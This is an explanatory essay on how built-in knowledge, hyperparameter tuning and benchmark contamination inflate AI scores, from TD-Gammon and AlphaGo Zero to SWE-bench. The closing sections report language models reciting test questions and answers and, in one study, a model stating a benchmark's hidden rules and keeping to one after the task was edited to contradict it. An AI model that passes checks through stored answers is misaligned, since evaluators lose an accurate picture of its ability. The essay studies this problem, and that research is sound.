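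Their champion began with all its weights at zero. In each round the program added a little random noise to the weights to make a challenger, and the two networks played pairs of games with the same dice and the sides swapped. If the challenger won three games out of four, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way toward the challenger's, without any calculation of which moves had been good. The requirement later rose to five out of six and then seven out of eight.

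Over 100,000 rounds, the champion's win rate against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences, rose from near 0% to 40%. The best evolved players reached about 45%. Pollack and Blair considered this roughly the standard of Tesauro's 1992 networks, and concluded that his learning method had helped but was not essential.

Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* by running his 1992 networks against Pubeval under the same conditions. The one with 20 hidden units won nearly 56% of its games. He estimated the gap at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human players, about the distance between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, he could not get above 41%. The weights stayed very small, so the network was in effect only adding up its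 inputs and did not capture how the value of one piece depends on the others.

Tesauro was right that the results were not equal, but Pollack and Blair's broader point still holds, because a method with almost no learning machinery took a network from hopeless to respectable play. Win rates are not additive, so nobody can say that 40/56 of the skill came from the game. But the comparison does show that the game and the self-play arrangement were enough for beginner-to-intermediate play, while Tesauro's formula was needed for much of the improvement beyond that.

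Both sides had explanations for why backgammon is so forgiving. The dice lead even a bad player into varied positions, and since pieces mostly move forward, games between random players eventually end. Pollack and Blair also had their network play itself and estimated each player's chance of winning at different stages. The chance typically stayed between 15% and 85% while the players could still hit each other's pieces, so a blunder seldom settled the game and the network could learn from the consequences of almost every move. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, who worked on chess, noted that several attempts to repeat the success in othello, Go and chess had been disappointing.

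Tesauro therefore also contributed by choosing the game, although that choice put no backgammon knowledge into the network. Pollack and Blair sensibly recommended that researchers who have refined a task and a representation to suit a learning method also try the weakest algorithm on the result, which takes little effort.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

Programs took much longer to beat top players at Go. The players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory, and there are far too many possible games for Deep Blue's kind of search. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

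AlphaGo used two neural networks. The first proposed moves, and it learned by predicting the moves of human experts and then by playing against itself. The second estimated who would win. Monte Carlo tree search used both networks to look ahead and also played out many quick games to the end. The networks received hand-made features of the position as well as the stones.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed much of this human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. Its only input was the stones on the board and their recent history. A single network both proposed moves and estimated the winner, and the search no longer played quick games to the end.

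In each position, the search explored 1,600 continuations, guided by the network, and produced improved probabilities $\pi$ for the possible moves. The finished game gave a result $z$, either +1 or −1. Training then reduced the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{T}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the network's estimate of the result and $p$ its own probabilities for the moves. The opening term is large when the network misjudges who will win, and the middle term is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ from growing too large. The network therefore copied the search, the better network made the search stronger, and the cycle began again.

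After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days and 29 million games, won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues rated all the versions on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time.

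| Program | Trained on human games | Hand-made input features | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network without search | No | No | 3,055 |

The comparison with Master is the most informative, because Master used the same basic algorithm and architecture but added human data and features. The self-taught program, which used neither, was 327 points stronger. A network of the same design trained on human games learned faster at first and predicted professional moves better, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

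Some of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee came from better network design rather than from dropping human knowledge. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games and found that a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and that combining the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. These gains came from the engineers' knowledge of neural networks, not of Go.

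Silver and colleagues also list the knowledge of Go that remained, which anyone adapting the program to another game would have to replace:

- The program had the exact rules, with the legal moves in every position, so the search could work out the effect of any sequence of moves. Games ended when both players passed or after 19 × 19 × 2 = 722 moves, as lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) also record.
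- During training it used Tromp–Taylor scoring, a precise version of the scoring rules that a computer can apply to an unfinished game.
- The input had the form of a 19 × 19 image, and the designers matched the network's structure to that grid.
- The program exploited the symmetry of Go. A rotated or reflected position has the same value, so one position could serve as several in training, and the search could look at it from a random angle. The input also showed every position from the point of view of the player to move.

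The list contains no strategy. AlphaGo Zero found standard corner sequences by itself and later came to prefer new ones. It also learned in a different order from human players, picking up "ladders" (capturing sequences that beginners learn early) surprisingly late.

### Was the search built-in knowledge?

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought this a serious overstatement. His paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. The first three would be at or near zero in a true blank slate, but none of the three was near zero in AlphaGo Zero.

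Marcus's main example of built-in knowledge in AlphaGo Zero is the tree search, which the programmers wrote and the program did not learn. He also points to the network's convolutional layers, which can recognise the same pattern of stones anywhere on the board. The team knew Go too, since the professional player Fan Hui was one of the paper's seventeen authors and ten of them had worked on the original AlphaGo. When DeepMind applied the method to chess, it stopped using rotated board positions, because chess lacks that symmetry. Marcus presumes that a person made that decision.

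Marcus contrasts the Go programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick actions. It was not given the rules and had no tree search. He infers that AlphaGo Zero was better at Go partly because people had built in more structure. This is plausible, but he assumes, without an experiment to test it, that the unaltered Atari system could not have learned to play Go at that level.

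The ratings support his view that search was important. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by 2,130 points, to slightly below AlphaGo Fan's. That drop understates the role of search, because the network had also learned by copying what search found during training.

One reply is that tree search is not knowledge about Go. Silver and colleagues' claim was about human examples and knowledge of the game, and looking ahead is useful in many games. AlphaZero, the successor that Marcus also discusses, used the same general method for Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). If priors are judged by how general they are, as Chollet suggests, a search procedure is a much more acceptable prior than a book of chess openings.

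But the search needed exact rules. MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2020), removed most of that requirement. It learned to turn a position into an internal list of numbers, to predict how that list would change after a move, and to estimate good moves and the likely result. The search used these predictions instead of the rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games.

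MuZero still received the legal moves in the actual position and the result of the game, people still chose the form of its inputs, and it still used search. But knowledge specific to Go is unlikely to explain the Go result, because a very similar method also learned *Pac-Man*.

Two of Marcus's points still hold. He notes that a person who plays Go can say whether the board is symmetrical, try to lose territory on purpose, or play on a board of another size, and that the trained program can do none of these without further training. The learning method is general, but each program it produces plays only one game. MuZero's designers also knew all the games in advance, so a stricter test would use games they did not know.

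Chollet's warning about practice also applies to AlphaGo Zero, whose 40-day version played 29 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 8,000 years to play that many. AlphaGo Zero's victories show that a program can learn to play superhuman Go with almost no human knowledge of the game, but they are weak evidence that it learns efficiently or would learn something else quickly.

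### The robot hand

In October 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, computed the sequence of turns, as OpenAI explained in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. A neural network controlled the hand's five fingers, which had to make those turns without dropping the cube. Many people assumed that the network had also learned to solve the puzzle.

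Handling the cube with a robot hand is a hard problem, and arguably a more interesting one than solving the puzzle, which computers had been able to do for decades. OpenAI trained the network entirely in simulation, varying properties such as the cube's size and friction and widening the range automatically as the network improved. People also designed a shaped reward, which gave the network points for getting closer to the next position, a bonus for reaching it, and a penalty for dropping the cube. They simplified the movement too, so that the hand always turned the top face and rolled the cube over to reach the others.

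The hand succeeded in 60% of trials when the cube needed 15 turns and in 20% when it needed 26, the maximum. Each network had only ten trials. The cube in those trials contained sensors that reported the angles of its faces, and the system did considerably worse when it relied on cameras alone.

The system learned nearly all of its finger control but none of the puzzle-solving. Nobody wrote rules for where each finger should go. The hand coped with disturbances that the simulation had not included, such as a rubber glove, two fingers tied together and a toy giraffe pushing at the cube. These tests are better evidence of the network's ability than the solved cube, because the solver played no part in them.

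### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five played *Dota 2*, a video game in which two teams of five "heroes" fight to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games.

These wins came in a reduced version of the game, with 17 heroes to choose from instead of more than 100 and without the items that let one player control several extra units. OpenAI's paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also describes parts of play that people scripted, including buying items, choosing which abilities to improve and controlling the courier that delivers equipment. The program received thousands of numbers about the state of the game directly from its software, while the humans had to read the screen.

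A game of *Dota 2* lasts about 45 minutes and involves thousands of decisions, so the final result gives little information about any one of them. People who knew the game therefore designed a shaped reward. The program gained 5 points for winning and lost 1 for dying, with smaller amounts for earning gold and experience or damaging buildings. It subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so it could not gain by cooperating with its opponents to collect points. Setting these values took knowledge of strategy that a novice would lack, such as how much gold is worth relative to a life.

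OpenAI had tested how much the rewards mattered in an earlier one-on-one version of the game. A program trained only on winning and losing learned about ten times more slowly than one trained with shaped rewards, which encode human advice about what to value. Its progress stalled for a while, but it still reached a semi-professional standard, good enough to beat most people. The best program with shaped rewards was clearly stronger.

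In the five-player game, the program learned to fight, move and coordinate its heroes without anyone scripting those skills. Its victory over OG does not show that it could also have learned the scripted parts or handled the full range of heroes.

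## How much of a score comes from tuning and from studying the test?

OpenAI's engineers put what they knew about *Dota 2* into their program. Engineers can also use what they know about a test, by building in solutions to its problems or by trying many versions of a system on it and reporting the best one. Either can raise the score a good deal without making the system better at anything else.

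### Stored answers and stored methods

In the extreme case, the program contains the answers. Hernández-Orallo calls this technique the "big switch": the program recognises which known problem it has been given and returns the solution its programmers stored for it. If a benchmark consists of 20 mazes that anyone can download, a program with a list of 20 routes scores 100% but has no route for a twenty-first maze. Block's conversation machine works the same way, but its list would be impossibly long, while a small benchmark's list may take an afternoon to write.

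Few researchers would submit such a program. Hernández-Orallo worries more broadly that people study the public problems, notice what works and build that into their systems. He thinks most systems contain something their makers learned from the benchmark. Researchers' good faith and a large set of problems limit the damage.

Programs written for human intelligence tests contain a method instead of a list of answers. In the 1960s Thomas Evans, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote ANALOGY to answer geometric questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five?" The program received a coded description of each figure's lines and curves, worked out rules for turning A into B, such as "remove the inner shape", and looked for the answer that a similar rule would produce from C. Later programs attempted number series and matrix puzzles, and in 2003 Pritika Sanghi and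 David Dowe showed that a fairly short program could score near the human average on several published IQ tests.

ANALOGY could answer questions Evans had never seen, so new questions of the same type would not have exposed it the way they would expose a big switch. But Evans had worked out the method, which was to split the figures into parts, describe how the parts change and compare the descriptions. Like the engineer in Chollet's IQ-test example, he had done work that a person taking the test has to do.

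### Evaluation overfitting

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) defined the general problem, evaluation overfitting, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. It occurs when an algorithm performs well in an evaluation but not in the target distribution, the range of conditions that the evaluation is meant to represent.

They were mainly concerned with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. One standard test is Mountain Car, a simulation of a car whose engine is too weak to drive straight out of a valley, so the driver has to rock it back and forth. Researchers know the best way to drive it, so a designer could write a program that drives that way from the start and beats every program that has to learn.

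Designers can gradually tailor a program to the test without meaning to. The simulator is public, so they can run it as often as they like while choosing the program's settings, and they learn more about the conditions of the final test with each run. Whiteson and colleagues analyse a designer who cares only about the score. They do not think real designers are like that, but a test that such a designer can't exploit also frees honest designers from worrying about their own bias.

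They propose replacing the single environment with a family of varied ones. The evaluator specifies a set of environments and the probability of drawing each one, and the score is the same weighted average as for tasks, but taken over environments. This protects the test because the designer does not know which environments the evaluator will draw. In one such family, used in competitions, a program has to keep a helicopter hovering in a wind that differs from trial to trial. The designer can prepare for wind in general, but the program still has to adapt to the wind in each trial.

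The method has an open and a secret version. In the open version, designers know the whole family of environments and can practise on as many samples as they like. This version suits comparisons made years apart, but a designer can still fit a program to a family that represents real conditions badly. In the secret version, designers see only a fixed set of sample environments, and a trusted third party runs the test on others. Whiteson and colleagues think the secret version is practical for a competition but probably not for tracking progress over time, because somebody would have to keep the secret for years.

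Whiteson and colleagues tried the open version on three programs that handled measurements such as position and speed in different ways. All three divided the range of each measurement into tiles and learned a value for each tile, which normally requires knowing the range beforehand. The adaptive program found the range as it ran, the baseline used a fixed range wide enough for every environment, and the "cheater" received the exact range each time. For varied versions of Mountain Car and two other standard tests, the researchers tried 3,024 combinations of settings for each program on 25 environments, then ran the best combination on 100 new ones.

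The adaptive program clearly beat the baseline on all three and roughly matched the cheater. In a single fixed environment it would have shown no advantage, because a designer could find the range by experiment and hard-code it. Whiteson and colleagues admit that they built the comparison to favour adaptation, but it does prove their narrower point that a fixed test cannot reward an ability that the designer's knowledge can replace.

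Seven years after that criticism, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) noted in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the most common benchmarks still trained and tested programs on the same environments. They built a game that generates new levels automatically and found that programs became specialised to the levels they had trained on.

### The best of several trials

Much of the effort behind a score goes into tuning, which means choosing the settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of a network or the size of its learning steps. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one that does best on validation examples, which they hold back from training for this purpose. Trying more combinations tends to turn up a better one.

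Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for how much better. Let $V$ be the score of one trial with randomly chosen settings, and $V_n^*$ the best score in $n$ independent trials. The best score is at most $v$ only if every trial is at most $v$, which has probability $P(V \le v)^n$. The probability that the best score is exactly $v$ is therefore the difference between two such terms, and the expected best score is

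$$E[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\bigl(P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\bigr)$$

Suppose each trial scores 70, 72, 74, 76 or 78 with equal chance. The expected score after one trial is the average, 74. With five trials, the chance that at least one scores 78 is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 0.672. The chance that the best score is 76 is 0.250, with 0.068 for 74, 0.010 for 72 and almost nothing for 70. The expected best score is therefore about 77.2, so the four extra trials raise it by 3.2 points. Another fifteen would add only 0.8, because no trial can score above 78.

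Suppose a rival method is one point better at every setting, so its trials score from 71 to 79. A researcher who tries it once should expect 75. If the researcher's own method gets five trials, it will usually appear to score higher, even though it is the worse method.

How much of the 3.2 points carries over to new examples depends on why the trials differed. If some settings suit the task better than others, the best one will keep most of its advantage on new examples of the same kind. If all the settings are equally good and the differences are luck, the top-scoring one will fall back to about 74. In real tuning, the differences usually come from both causes.

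The formula is exact when the probabilities are known, but researchers have to estimate them from the trials they ran. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the resulting estimate is too low on average. Suppose the five scores above came from five actual trials. The formula treats a budget of five as five random draws from those scores. The draws can repeat a score and miss the 78, so the estimate is 77.2. Tang and colleagues instead average the best score over every possible group of $n$ different trials. There is only one group of five, so their estimate is 78. In a simulation based on real document classifiers, with 25 trials each, the original estimate ranked the wrong classifier first at budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

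### Comparisons between methods

In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, the statistician David Hand (2006) argued that published comparisons exaggerated progress in classification, the task of assigning items to categories. He picked ten data sets at random and compared three error rates for each: the rate from always guessing the most common category, the rate from a simple linear method that dates from 1936, and the best rate he could find in the literature. On a set of diabetes data, for example, guessing was wrong 35.0% of the time, the linear method 22.1% and the best method 19.8%. The linear method achieved 12.9 points of the best method's 15.2-point improvement over guessing, or 85%. That was the lowest share among the ten data sets, and in seven the share was above 90%.

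On one data set the linear method still had an error rate of 8.3%, against 1.4% for the best method, so the remaining share is not always trivial. But most of the gaps were small enough for the experimenter's skill to affect the comparison. Hand points out that experts get better results from the methods they know, and that inventors often run the comparisons that establish their own methods. He also quotes a colleague's "ping-pong theorem" that if one team reveals the performance of its best model, a second team can beat it, and the first can then beat the second.

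The statistician Jerome Friedman replied in his *Comment* (2006) that hype about new methods does not show a lack of important progress. In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand agreed that there had been substantial advances but maintained that people overestimated them. The ten data sets cannot settle this, because they show that differences were often small but not how much of each difference came from effort.

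Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested the effect of effort directly by giving three network designs the same intensive tuning. These were the LSTM, from 1997, and two designs from 2016 with better published results. Each had to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of text. The score was perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 60 equally likely words. An automatic tuner searched for the best settings, using about 1,500 trials for the strongest LSTM.

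| Design | Published perplexity | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS (a design found by automated search) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All these models had between 24 and 28 million weights, and the published LSTM figure is the best earlier one that Melis and colleagues list. With equal tuning, the LSTM moved from last place to first. Melis and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points and concluded that a difference of 1.0 is reliable, so the LSTM's lead over the other two was more than noise. They could not rule out that their setup favoured the LSTM, but thought it more likely that the highway network's developers had already tuned it well and that earlier researchers had neglected the LSTM.

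Melis and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of tuning carries over to other text. On a second collection, an LSTM with the settings chosen for the Penn Treebank reached a perplexity of 76.3, while a model of the same size and depth tuned on that collection reached 65.9. Someone who uses the LSTM on new text therefore cannot count on the improvement without tuning it again.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, found much the same for image generators. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains one network to make images and another to tell them from real ones. The researchers compared seven versions on four sets of images, trying 100 random combinations of settings for each version on each set. They measured the distance between the generated and real images, so lower scores were better, and retrained each winning combination 50 times to see how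 much luck mattered.

None of the seven versions scored best on every dataset. One had the best score on photographs of faces (30.0, where lower is better) and the worst on handwritten digits (20.3, against 6.7 for the best). With enough tuning, most versions reached similar scores, and a "bad" version with a large tuning budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any version consistently beat the one in the original 2014 paper. They used nearly the same network structure throughout, and they note that larger networks might show bigger differences.

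### Newer methods

This still happens with current methods. *The Well* is a large collection of physics simulations for training networks to predict how a system, such as a fluid, will change. The paper introducing it gave example results for a few networks, with little or no tuning and at most 12 hours per training run. Later researchers used those results as the standard to beat.

Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, tuned one of these types of network by trying dozens of combinations of settings for each task, with the same limit per run. Their networks had lower errors than both published versions of that type on 15 of the 17 tasks, even though their input was only the current state of the system and the published versions used up to four states. On a simulation of two fluids mixing, where always predicting the average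 gives an error of 1.0, the published networks had errors above 10. The tuned network's error was 0.13, at least 75 times smaller.

On several other tasks the ratio was close to 1, so no standard correction would fit all the published figures. Pincha and colleagues trained each chosen network only once, so the small differences are uncertain. They also decline to conclude that their type of network is best, because they did not tune the other types.

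Researchers who recheck claimed improvements often find that the older method was not tuned enough. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Thorough tuning removed most of the advantage reported for newer optimizers over the usual choice, AdamW. For a model with 1.2 billion weights, the best alternatives were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

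*When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) corrects the researchers' own earlier analysis. On one set of sound recordings, their new method scored about 0.97 and a simple untuned method scored 0.55, a gain of 42 points. A stronger method with tuning scored about 0.90, which reduced the gain to 7 points.

People also tune the prompt, the text that tells a language model what to do. They write or generate many prompts, test them on benchmark questions and keep the best. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a "winner's curse", because the winning prompt owes part of its score to luck on those particular questions. The paper argues that evaluators should estimate how well the whole procedure, including the tuning, would do on new questions. A separate problem is that the model may have seen the questions in its training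 data.

The method starts with the best few candidates from the prompt search. It repeatedly splits a fresh pool of questions into two parts, using one to decide how much weight to give each candidate and the other to score the result. In tests with eleven models on a hard multiple-choice benchmark, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

Tuning can even make a system worse outside the test. *Bad Genius* (2026) studied automatic methods for improving the software that supplies a model with prompts and tools. On questions that required subject knowledge, the best method scored 12 points higher than the original software on the released benchmark but 2.67 points lower on an altered version, where the other methods did worse still.

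### When tuning is legitimate

Tuning a program for the job it will do is not cheating. An insurance office that wants to sort its own letters should tune its program on those letters, because it doesn't need the program to work on anyone else's. Whiteson and colleagues call this fitting, which means customising a system to the target distribution at the expense of conditions outside it, and they consider it always desirable. They distinguish it from overfitting, which means customising a system to the evaluation at the expense of the target distribution. The same adjustment can be either, depending on what the system is for.

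This defence is sound when people will use the tuned system itself and the test resembles that use. But the resemblance may not last. Hand describes two models that predicted which customers of a British bank would fail to repay two-year loans. The more complex model was better at first. But the bank could not know who had repaid until two years had passed, so it could not have finished building either model until about its 40,000th customer. By then the customers had changed and the complex model's lead was fading.

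The defence does not cover a claim that one method is better than another, because readers then need to know how much effort each method received. Dodge and colleagues compared two text classifiers with 50 trials each. The simpler one had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the other, a neural network, was better for larger budgets. Each ranking is correct for its range of budgets, so a report that omits the budget can support either.

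Giving two methods the same number of trials does not guarantee a fair comparison, because one may have more settings to explore, or years of experience may already have narrowed the sensible range for one of them. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule could make comparisons fair, but they note that if a method with a small tuning budget beats one with a large budget, more tuning of the winner would not change the result. If the method with the large budget wins, the reason may be the method, the budget or both.

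They therefore ask researchers to report their effort instead of trying to equalise it. Their checklist, together with the problems above, suggests that a report should state:

- which settings the researchers tried, over what ranges, and how they chose among them;
- how many trials each method received, including the older methods in the comparison, and how long a trial took on what hardware;
- the spread of scores across the trials, or the expected best score for each budget, as well as the final figure;
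- whether anyone used the test questions to choose settings or prompts, and how the system does on questions that played no part in the choice;
- the score with default settings, which shows what a new user would get without the extra work.

Researchers can supply most of this without running new experiments, since they already have the trial results. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a leading language-technology conference in 2018 and found that few did so. While 74% gave at least some of the best settings, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. Dodge and colleagues also tried to match the published score of one well-known question-answering system, and estimated that this would take 55 trials and 18 days of computing on a graphics processor. The original paper had reported neither the tuning nor how much computing it took.

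## Does knowledge learned from human data count as built in?

Deep Blue's engineers chose about 8,000 features by hand and could have listed them all. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text (pre-training), then train it further on conversations and on tasks with checkable answers (post-training). They write hardly any rules about medicine or programming, but people wrote nearly all of the text and chose the tasks.

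Built-in knowledge is knowledge that people put into a system by design, and it is hard to say whether a language model's knowledge meets that definition. No one gave the model its facts about antibiotics one at a time, as Cohen and Axline gave MYCIN its rules. But developers select the training data, and they can do so with a particular test in mind.

### Buying skill with data

Chollet argues that developers can reach any level of skill at a task they know in advance by giving a system unlimited prior knowledge or unlimited training data, without making it better at anything else.

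Data can do this, as in his table of stored situations, because a new case is hardly new if the training included one very like it. Suppose the task is to give the right number for any input between 0 and 1, and the right number never changes by more than $L$ per unit of input. A table divides the range into $N$ equal intervals, stores the right number for the middle of each, and always returns the nearest entry. No input is further than $1/(2N)$ from an entry, so

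$$\text{largest error} \le \frac{L}{2N}$$

With $L = 2$ and 1,000 entries, the error never exceeds 0.001 for inputs between 0 and 1. The table would do very well on a test with fresh inputs from that range, although it contains no rule for the task. For an input of 5 it would return its last entry, which could be wrong by about 8.

The table grows quickly with the number of inputs. With five inputs instead of one, and 1,000 intervals for each, it needs $10^{15}$ entries. Developers can therefore get skill from data most easily where examples are very easy to generate, as in a video game that runs on their own computers. Chollet cites a study in which 30 million training examples were too few for learning to drive. OpenAI Five practised *Dota 2* for the equivalent of 45,000 years and won nearly all of its public games, but even that dense a sample left gaps. Within days of its public release,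 some players below champion level had found strategies that beat it reliably.

Chollet compared the neural networks of 2019 to a table of this kind. He accepted that later networks might generalize better, but said that beating people at a game after training on unlimited data would not be enough to show this.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Researchers who build in what they know get better results at once, which is satisfying, but the gains level off. Meanwhile computation keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years systems that use it for search and learning pull ahead.

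Sutton's examples include speech recognition, where programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods from the 1970s onward. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other hand-chosen shapes. His chess example is weaker than he makes it sound, because Deep Blue combined massive search with hand-chosen features. Go supports him much better, because AlphaGo Zero beat a very similar program that learned from human games and used hand-chosen features. Sutton wanted systems that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

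The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied a week later that the human work had only moved to designing the networks and their training procedure, and to collecting and labelling examples. For instance, people design the structure of image-labelling networks so that an object counts as the same object anywhere in the picture. Brooks mentions a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No driver would make that mistake, because stop signs are red, but the network had not learned the complicated relation between a camera's pixels and an object's real colour. An engineer could build in a stage that corrects for lighting. If people instead assemble a huge labelled training set, Brooks considers that "just as much building knowledge in".

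Brooks is right about the amount of human effort, but engineering and labelling supply different things. An engineer who writes the colour stage has to know how to correct for lighting, while someone who labels a photograph "stop sign" only has to recognise one. The labels supply right answers, and the network has to find a method, which may be worse than the engineer's (as with the tape) or better than any that people know (as with AlphaGo Zero's openings). Brooks also thought the cost of all that computation would make the approach unsustainable, a prediction that has held up poorly.

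Sutton also finds language models hard to classify. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether they follow the bitter lesson. Sutton answered that they clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that a model could start from human text and then learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that in practice people who start with human knowledge get locked into it.

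Neither side's argument settles how to read a score, because "human data" covers very different things. Think of three students with full marks in the same exam. One saw the paper beforehand, another worked through hundreds of past papers, and the last understands the subject well enough to do a different kind of exam. Training data can put a model in any of these positions:

| What training supplied | The same question, altered | A fresh question of a familiar type | An unfamiliar type of task |
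|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Often the old answer | Fails | Fails |
| Practice at a task type | Mostly succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| General skill | Succeeds | Succeeds | Often succeeds |

A real model is usually a mixture, with stored answers to some questions on a test and enough skill to work out others.

### Stored answers

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming. Its 500 problems come from bugs that programmers had already fixed in public Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it never sees.

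OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's decision in February to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The first is that many of its tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description.

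The second reason is that models had trained on the repairs. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three others, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem text for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI does not report how many problems each model could recall, so the test shows that the models had seen some of this material but not how much that raised their scores.

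The faulty tests provide a rough check on that. By September 2026 the top score was 97.00%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). The model with that score failed only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. A model familiar with a project's conventions could guess some of the unstated requirements, but exposure to the original repairs is a more likely explanation for passing dozens of these problems.

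*BenchChecker* (2026) measured the effect of contamination by removing the contaminated problems and recalculating the ten best scores. The scores fell by up to 11.8% of their original value on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a harder test of the same kind. OpenAI had found less recall on SWE-Bench Pro and recommended it as a replacement, but a later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

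Some newer models can recite most of a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four models that had only been pre-trained. The researchers gave each one a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next test questions in order, with their answers and, in one case, the original's spelling mistake. It reproduced 96.3% of one set of programming problems and 80.1% of a set of school mathematics questions, counting only exact matches of question and answer together.

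The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last among the four. The lower figure understates ERNIE's ability, since the model could presumably have solved some of those questions without the leak. Another of the four, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, lost only 1.5 points.

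Changing a question can reveal that a model is relying on a stored answer. One programming test includes a task to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, but the instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. In an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, Kimi K3.1 stated hidden rules of this kind in 23.3% of its attempts, and it kept applying one of these rules after the researchers edited the task to contradict it.

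### Practised task types

Developers also train models on whole types of task, often with material that people produce for the purpose. A training environment for programming, for example, contains code with a bug and tests that check the fix. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. The people who build the environment supply the goal and the check, much as Samuel did for his checkers program, and the model has to find the method.

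These environments are expensive, and companies sell them. Labelbox, a sponsor of Patel's interview, advertised "hyperrealistic RL [reinforcement learning] environments" and a large network of subject experts to help make them. The advertisement is evidence of a market, but it doesn't show which laboratories buy, how much they pay, or, most important for interpreting a score, how closely the tasks resemble published tests.

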